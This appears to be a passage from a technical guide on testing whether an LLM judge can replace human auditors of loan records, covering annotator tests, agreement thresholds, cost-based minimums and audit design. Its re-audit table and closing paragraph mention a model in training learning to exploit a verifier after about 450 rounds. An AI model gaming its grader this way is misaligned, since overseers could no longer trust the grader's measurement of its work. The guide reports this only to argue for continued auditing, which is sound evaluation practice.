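Calderon and two colleagues proposed the alternative annotator test in January 2025. As Calderon, Reichart and Dror (2025), in *The Alternative Annotator Test for LLM-as-a-Judge*, describe it, the test needs at least three people who have labelled the same items, and 50 to 100 items are usually enough. It checks whether the judge fits the group's labels about as well as one of its members does. With auditors A, B and C and 100 loan records, it works like this:

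1. Leave out A. On each record, count how many of B and C chose the same label as the judge, and how many chose the same label as A.
2. Give the judge credit for every record on which its count is at least as high as A's, and give A credit in the same way. Both get credit for a tie. Suppose the judge sides with B and C against A on 6 records, A sides with them against the judge on 10, and the other 84 are ties. The judge gets credit on 90% of records and A on 94%.
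3. Subtract a margin from A's share, because a judge costs less than a person. Calderon and colleagues suggest 0.2 for experts, 0.15 for trained workers and 0.1 for crowdworkers. Then test whether the judge's share is significantly higher than what remains. With a margin of 0.2, the comparison is 90% against 74%, and the judge wins.
4. Repeat the comparison for B and C, and correct for running three tests, since each is another chance to win by luck. With the recommended correction (Benjamini-Yekutieli), the judge needs p-values below about 0.018 against two auditors, or below about 0.027 against all three.
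5. Pass the judge if it wins against at least half of the auditors.

The result depends heavily on the margin. With a margin of 0.1, the comparison with A would be 90% against 84%, and 100 records would be too few to establish a win (p = 0.07). Calderon and colleagues found the same sensitivity with six models on ten datasets. Nearly every model passed on nearly every dataset when the margin was above 0.3, and nearly all failed when it was below 0.05. They suggest the largest margins for experts, because experts' time is expensive. A bank that employs experts because mistakes are costly would seem to need a smaller margin, although the paper does list the cost of mistakes as a reason to choose a different one.

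Results also varied within a dataset. On images of skin lesions, all the models passed the test for questions about colour but struggled with questions about shape. Calderon and colleagues therefore advise testing each aspect separately, which for a grader means testing each label.

For rare labels, the basic version has a serious flaw, because it can pass a program that never applies the label. Suppose 8 of the 100 loan records contain an unsupported claim and all three auditors flag only those 8. A program that never flags anything ties with each auditor on the other 92 records, so it gets credit on 92% of the records while each auditor gets credit on 100%. With either the expert margin or a margin of 0.15, the program beats all three auditors and passes with a recall of zero.

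Calderon and colleagues acknowledge this problem and offer a weighted version in which each class counts equally. The program that never flags would then trail by 50 points and fail. But the weighting makes the result depend heavily on the eight faulty records, and the 100 records provide only as much information as about 29 equally weighted ones. Even with a large sample and a margin of 0.2, a judge that raised no false alarms but missed just under 40% of the errors would pass.

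### Mixed panels

The alternative annotator test requires the same people to label every item, which is impractical when a team divides the work. AltRA-Test (Omar, Dror and colleagues, 2026) lets different people label different items, as long as each item has at least three human labels.

The test builds many pairs of panels. For each pair, it draws records at random with replacement and picks three human labels for each record. It then makes a copy in which the judge's label replaces one of the three. If the judge follows the same signal as the people, agreement in the mixed panel should be about as high as in the human one. The test measures agreement with Krippendorff's alpha and allows a small loss:

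allowed loss = 0.1 × (1 − alpha of the human panel)

The judge passes if the mixed panel stays within the allowed loss in at least 95% of the pairs. The allowed loss is smaller when people agree more closely. It is 0.02 at an alpha of 0.80 and 0.06 at an alpha of 0.40.

Omar and colleagues tested 18 models as judges on 20 datasets of text, images, audio and video. Not every model can handle every kind of material, so there were 201 pairs of judge and dataset. The judge passed in 71 pairs (35%) with the default prompt, which asks for step-by-step reasoning, and in 95 pairs (47%) with its best of up to five prompting methods. Some of that increase may be luck, since each extra method gives a judge another chance to pass on the same items. A team that chooses a prompt this way should test it again on new records.

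Whether a judge passed depended more on the dataset than on the judge. Every judge passed the test for the sentiment of restaurant reviews, and none passed it for the datasets about persuasion, loneliness or hate speech. One image dataset had known correct answers, which made it possible to check the test itself. Eight of the nine combinations of judge and prompt that were at least as accurate as the average person passed, and none of the 36 less accurate combinations did.

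About 100 items are often enough to test whether a grader can replace human auditors. In simulations, AltRA-Test accepted 88% of the graders that were better than the humans when it used 100 items and 98% when it used 200, while accepting fewer than 5% of the worse ones. Yes-or-no labels need more items than labels with several categories, so an item bank for testing "unsupported claim" should have more than 100.

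### A pass depends on the auditors

AltRA-Test would reject the program that never flags anything. Suppose, as in the earlier example, that auditors catch 90% of unsupported claims and wrongly flag 1% of clean records. Three such auditors would have an alpha of about 0.79, and replacing one of them with that program would lower it to 0.37.

The result for the loan grader is less clear. The table below compares it with two groups of auditors, assuming that everyone's errors are independent:

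| Share of errors each auditor catches | Alpha, three auditors | Alpha, two auditors and the grader | Lowest alpha allowed | Result with enough records |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 0.79 | 0.72 | 0.76 | Fail |
| 70% | 0.58 | 0.58 | 0.54 | Pass |

The grader's recall is 0.78 in both rows, but it passes only when it is compared with careless auditors. Passing therefore doesn't show that its recall is high enough for the bank. Calderon and colleagues warn that their test has the same weakness and tell researchers to publish how well the human annotators agree with each other. Omar and colleagues recommend that this agreement reach an alpha of at least 0.2, because even a judge that labels at random can pass when it is below 0.1.

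A pass also means only that the judge is comparable to one typical auditor. Suppose the bank now takes the majority label of three auditors who each catch 70% of errors and whose misses are independent. The majority catches 78%, so replacing all three with a judge as good as one of them would lower recall.

Neither test can detect mistakes that the judge shares with the auditors. If they all accept "permanent" because it sounds plausible, they agree perfectly. The sample may also contain no cases of a very rare label. "Misapplied policy" is truly present in 40 of 9,800 loan records, so about two-thirds of random samples of 100 records would include none.

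Labels that a program can recompute, such as "calculation error", need a different kind of test. Omar and colleagues designed theirs for labels that human judgment defines, not for questions such as whether a mathematical answer is correct. If a correct program found a wrong sum that the auditors had overlooked, it would lower the panel's agreement, so the bank should test the code on sums with known results instead.

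### What essay scoring adds

Exam providers had to answer a similar question when they began using software to score essays. Williamson, Xi and Breyer (2012), in *A Framework for Evaluation and Use of Automated Scoring*, set out guidelines that became widely used. According to Casabianca, McCaffrey and colleagues (2023), in *Exploration of the Proportional Reduction in Mean-Squared Error for Evaluating Automated Scores*, these are the usual thresholds:

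| Measure | Threshold |
|---|---|
| Agreement between program and person (quadratic weighted kappa or correlation) | At least 0.70 |
| Loss compared with agreement between two people | Less than 0.10 |
| Difference between the program's and people's mean scores | Less than 0.15 standard deviations |

Quadratic weighted kappa is a version of kappa for graded scores that penalizes each disagreement by the square of its size, so a two-point difference counts four times as much as a one-point difference. The 0.70 threshold comes from the idea that the program should account for about half of the variation in human scores (0.70² = 0.49). Williamson and colleagues wrote their specific guidelines for automated scores that complement human scoring in high-stakes tests, so meeting them was not meant to justify removing human scorers altogether.

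Later work found that whether a machine meets these thresholds depends heavily on the human scores. Loukina, Madnani and colleagues (2020), in *Using PRMSE to evaluate automated scoring systems*, simulated 10,000 responses and compared one fixed set of machine scores with different pairs of raters. The machine's correlation with the raters' average was 0.86 when the raters agreed closely and 0.69 when they didn't, so the same scores could pass or fail the first threshold. On the second threshold, the machine looked best when the human scores were least reliable, because it agreed with the noisiest raters by as much as 0.30 more than they agreed with each other.

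Matching the agreement between two people can also be too low a target. In *Has Automated Essay Scoring Reached Sufficient Accuracy?*, Uto (2026) simulated raters who agreed with each other at a weighted kappa of 0.68. Averaging two raters' scores removes some of the noise, so a program with errors as large as one rater's should reach about 0.75 against the average. A perfect program should reach 0.90. A program that reached only 0.68 against the average would therefore be less accurate than a single rater.

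High agreement can coincide with poor prediction. Casabianca and colleagues mention a test question on which the program had a weighted kappa of 0.86 and almost the same mean score as people, but a proportional reduction in mean-squared error of only 0.25 out of a maximum of 1. That measure estimates how much better the program predicts a response's true score (the average it would get from many raters) than guessing the overall mean every time would.

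Weighted kappa also applies a fixed penalty to each size of disagreement, and *Beyond Holistic Scores* (2026) notes that these penalties may not match what matters in the scoring guide. *Best Practices for Constructed-Response Scoring* (2021), from ETS, the testing company where Williamson and colleagues worked, says there is generally no single acceptable threshold. The right threshold depends on how people will use the scores and what harm could follow, and whoever sets it must justify it.

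### Setting the minimum for one label

For an error label, the bank can derive its minimums from the costs of a miss and a false alarm. These costs depend on what happens after a flag. Suppose that catching an unsupported claim saves the bank $200, and that a person reads every flagged record at a cost of $20. Reading flags pays for itself if:

precision × $200 > $20

This gives a minimum precision of 0.10. Now suppose a flag automatically rejects the application, and a wrongful rejection costs $600. The condition becomes:

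precision × $200 > (1 − precision) × $600

The minimum is now 0.75. The same label from the same grader can be good enough to select records for review but not to reject applicants.

The minimum recall depends on how many misses the bank can accept. If each miss costs $200 and the bank will tolerate a loss of $50,000 per batch, it can accept 250 misses. If the batch has 820 faulty records, the grader has to catch at least 570 of them, a recall of about 0.70.

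The lower end of the 95% interval has to clear each minimum, because the estimate could be high by chance:

| Requirement | Minimum | Estimate | 95% interval | Met? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Precision, if a person reads each flag | 0.10 | 0.80 | 0.74 to 0.85 | Yes |
| Precision, if a flag rejects the application | 0.75 | 0.80 | 0.74 to 0.85 | No |
| Recall | 0.70 | 0.78 | 0.62 to 0.89 | No |

Both failures may be due to the audit being too small. With the 500 extra labels on flagged records considered earlier, the range for precision would start at about 0.77, which clears the minimum. For recall to clear its minimum, auditors would need to read about 1,000 passed records in total instead of 300, assuming they keep finding errors in 2% of them. If the true recall is below 0.70, more auditing won't help, and the bank has to improve the grader or keep people on the task.

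The bank should set the minimums before it sees the results, since it is easy to justify a minimum that the grader already meets. It should also compare the grader with the current human audit. If one auditor reads a random tenth of the records and catches 90% of the errors in them, the audit finds about 74 of the 820 errors, while the grader finds 640. A grader can be worse than an auditor on any single record and still catch far more errors, because it checks every record.

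The procedure leads to different decisions for the other two labels. "Calculation error" has a precision and recall of 0.99, and a program can check the arithmetic, so people can stop checking sums once they have tested the code. "Misapplied policy" has a precision of 0.05, so reviewers would read an average of 20 flagged records to find one real case. At $20 per record, finding that case costs $400. The flags are worth reading only if catching a misapplied policy saves more than $400, and the grader would still miss half of the cases.

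If the bank only needs to know the share of faulty records, these minimums may be unnecessary, because the bank can correct the grader's overall rate with a sample of human labels.

### What an audit with no misses proves

Suppose auditors read 300 passed records and find no errors at all. The rule of three gives the highest error rate that is still reasonably compatible with that result. If the true rate is p, the chance of finding no errors in n records is (1 − p)^n. Setting this to 5% and solving for p gives approximately:

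p = 3 / n

For 300 records this is 1%, so the 9,000 passed records could still contain 90 errors. (The Wilson interval allowed up to 114, mainly because its upper limit leaves a 2.5% chance of a higher rate, where the rule of three leaves 5%.)

How much this matters depends on how many errors the grader has caught. The table shows the lowest recall compatible with a clean audit for a common label and a rare one:

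| Passed records read, no errors found | Highest error rate | Possible misses among 9,000 | Lowest recall, 640 errors caught | Lowest recall, 20 errors caught |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 3% | 270 | 0.70 | 0.07 |
| 300 | 1% | 90 | 0.88 | 0.18 |
| 1,000 | 0.3% | 27 | 0.96 | 0.43 |

For the common label, 300 clean records are strong evidence. For the rare label, even 1,000 leave open the possibility that the grader misses more than half of the cases. To show a recall of at least 0.80 with 20 errors caught, the bank would have to rule out more than five misses, which would take about 3,500 clean records. (The rule itself gives 5,400, but it ignores the fact that such a sample covers much of the batch.)

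That is a strong argument against fully replacing human audit for a rare and costly label. The bank could reduce the work by sampling riskier groups of passed records more heavily, but only if it can predict where the misses are.

The rule also assumes that the auditors notice every error. If they catch only 90% of them, a clean audit of 300 records is compatible with about 100 misses instead of 90.

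### Which records people still read

Replacing human audit can mean several different arrangements. With 10,000 loan records, of which the grader flags 800, passes 9,000 and abstains on 200, the main options are:

| Arrangement | Records people read | Unsupported claims left unfound, if people make no mistakes | What the bank can measure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full replacement | 0 | 180 among passed records and 80 among abstentions | Nothing new about the grader's errors |
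| People read flags and abstentions | 1,000 | 180 | Precision |
| People also read 300 random passed records | 1,300 | About 174 | Precision and recall |

Reading the flagged records removes the 160 false alarms, and reading the abstentions finds another 80 errors. Neither step catches the 180 errors in passed records. The random audit finds only about six of those, so it serves to measure the misses rather than correct them. Without it, the bank could not tell whether recall had fallen.

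Full replacement is easiest to defend when a program can determine the label or a wrong label does little harm. For "unsupported claim", the last arrangement is the safest of the three, and it requires 87% less reading than auditing every record.

Texas uses a similar arrangement for school tests. In spring 2024, software scored all 9.69 million written responses in reading and language arts (Texas Education Agency, *Texas STAAR RLA Spring 2024 Administration*). People then scored a random sample of about 10%, most responses with unusual features, and the tenth of all responses with the lowest software confidence. They could not see the software's score, and their score was final. In all, people scored 28.2% of responses.

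Staff used the random sample to monitor the software and the human scorers every day, and to retrain the software on that spring's responses before using it to rescore the whole set. The agency reports that the software performed poorly on the low-confidence responses, which suggests that it was sending people the difficult cases. The random sample is still necessary because software can also give a wrong score with high confidence.

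A continuing audit has to track recall as well as the number of misses auditors find. Suppose the bank switches to the stronger loan model, with its 2% error rate and subtler errors, and the grader's recall falls to 0.20. Out of 9,800 records, the grader would now pass about 157 faulty ones, compared with 180 before. Auditors who read 300 passed records would find about five misses instead of six, so they would see no sign of a problem. They would notice the drop in recall only by comparing the misses with the errors the grader caught, which would fall from 640 to 39.

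### When to audit again

An audit describes one grader on one kind of material. Center for Assessment's *Balancing Skepticism and Utility in Machine Scoring* says that scoring models for tests don't carry over to new questions without further training and validation, which makes every question "its own research project". A bank with a stable form and policy has an easier task, but these changes should each trigger a new audit:

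| Change | What may go wrong | What to do |
|---|---|---|
| A new model writes the records | Errors become rarer or harder to spot | Collect new human labels |
| A new version of the judge, or a new prompt or output limit | Recall and specificity both shift | Regrade records that people have already labelled |
| A new schema | Checks fail on valid records, or a required field leads the model to invent a value | Retest the code and collect new labels |
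| A new lending policy or type of document | The label's meaning changes, or the judge meets unfamiliar material | Revise the instructions and collect new labels |
| A model trains against the grader | The model learns to produce faults that the grader accepts | Audit new outputs throughout training |
| A sudden change in the share of flags or abstentions | The cause could be the records or the grader | Audit flagged and passed records |

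A change to the judge is the easiest to check, because the records and their human labels stay the same. The bank can run the new judge on its 500 audited records, keeping each record's old weight of 4 or 30 whatever the new judge decides. But if the team used those records to improve the prompt, the bank needs new ones for a fair test. The bank should also stay on one exact version of the judge where the provider allows this, since a provider may update a model without changing its name.

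A grader needs the closest attention when it is used in training, because the model's outputs keep changing in response to it. Huang and colleagues trained a verifier further, and it seemed to work for about 450 rounds before the model learned to exploit it. An audit that ended at round 400 could have missed the problem.
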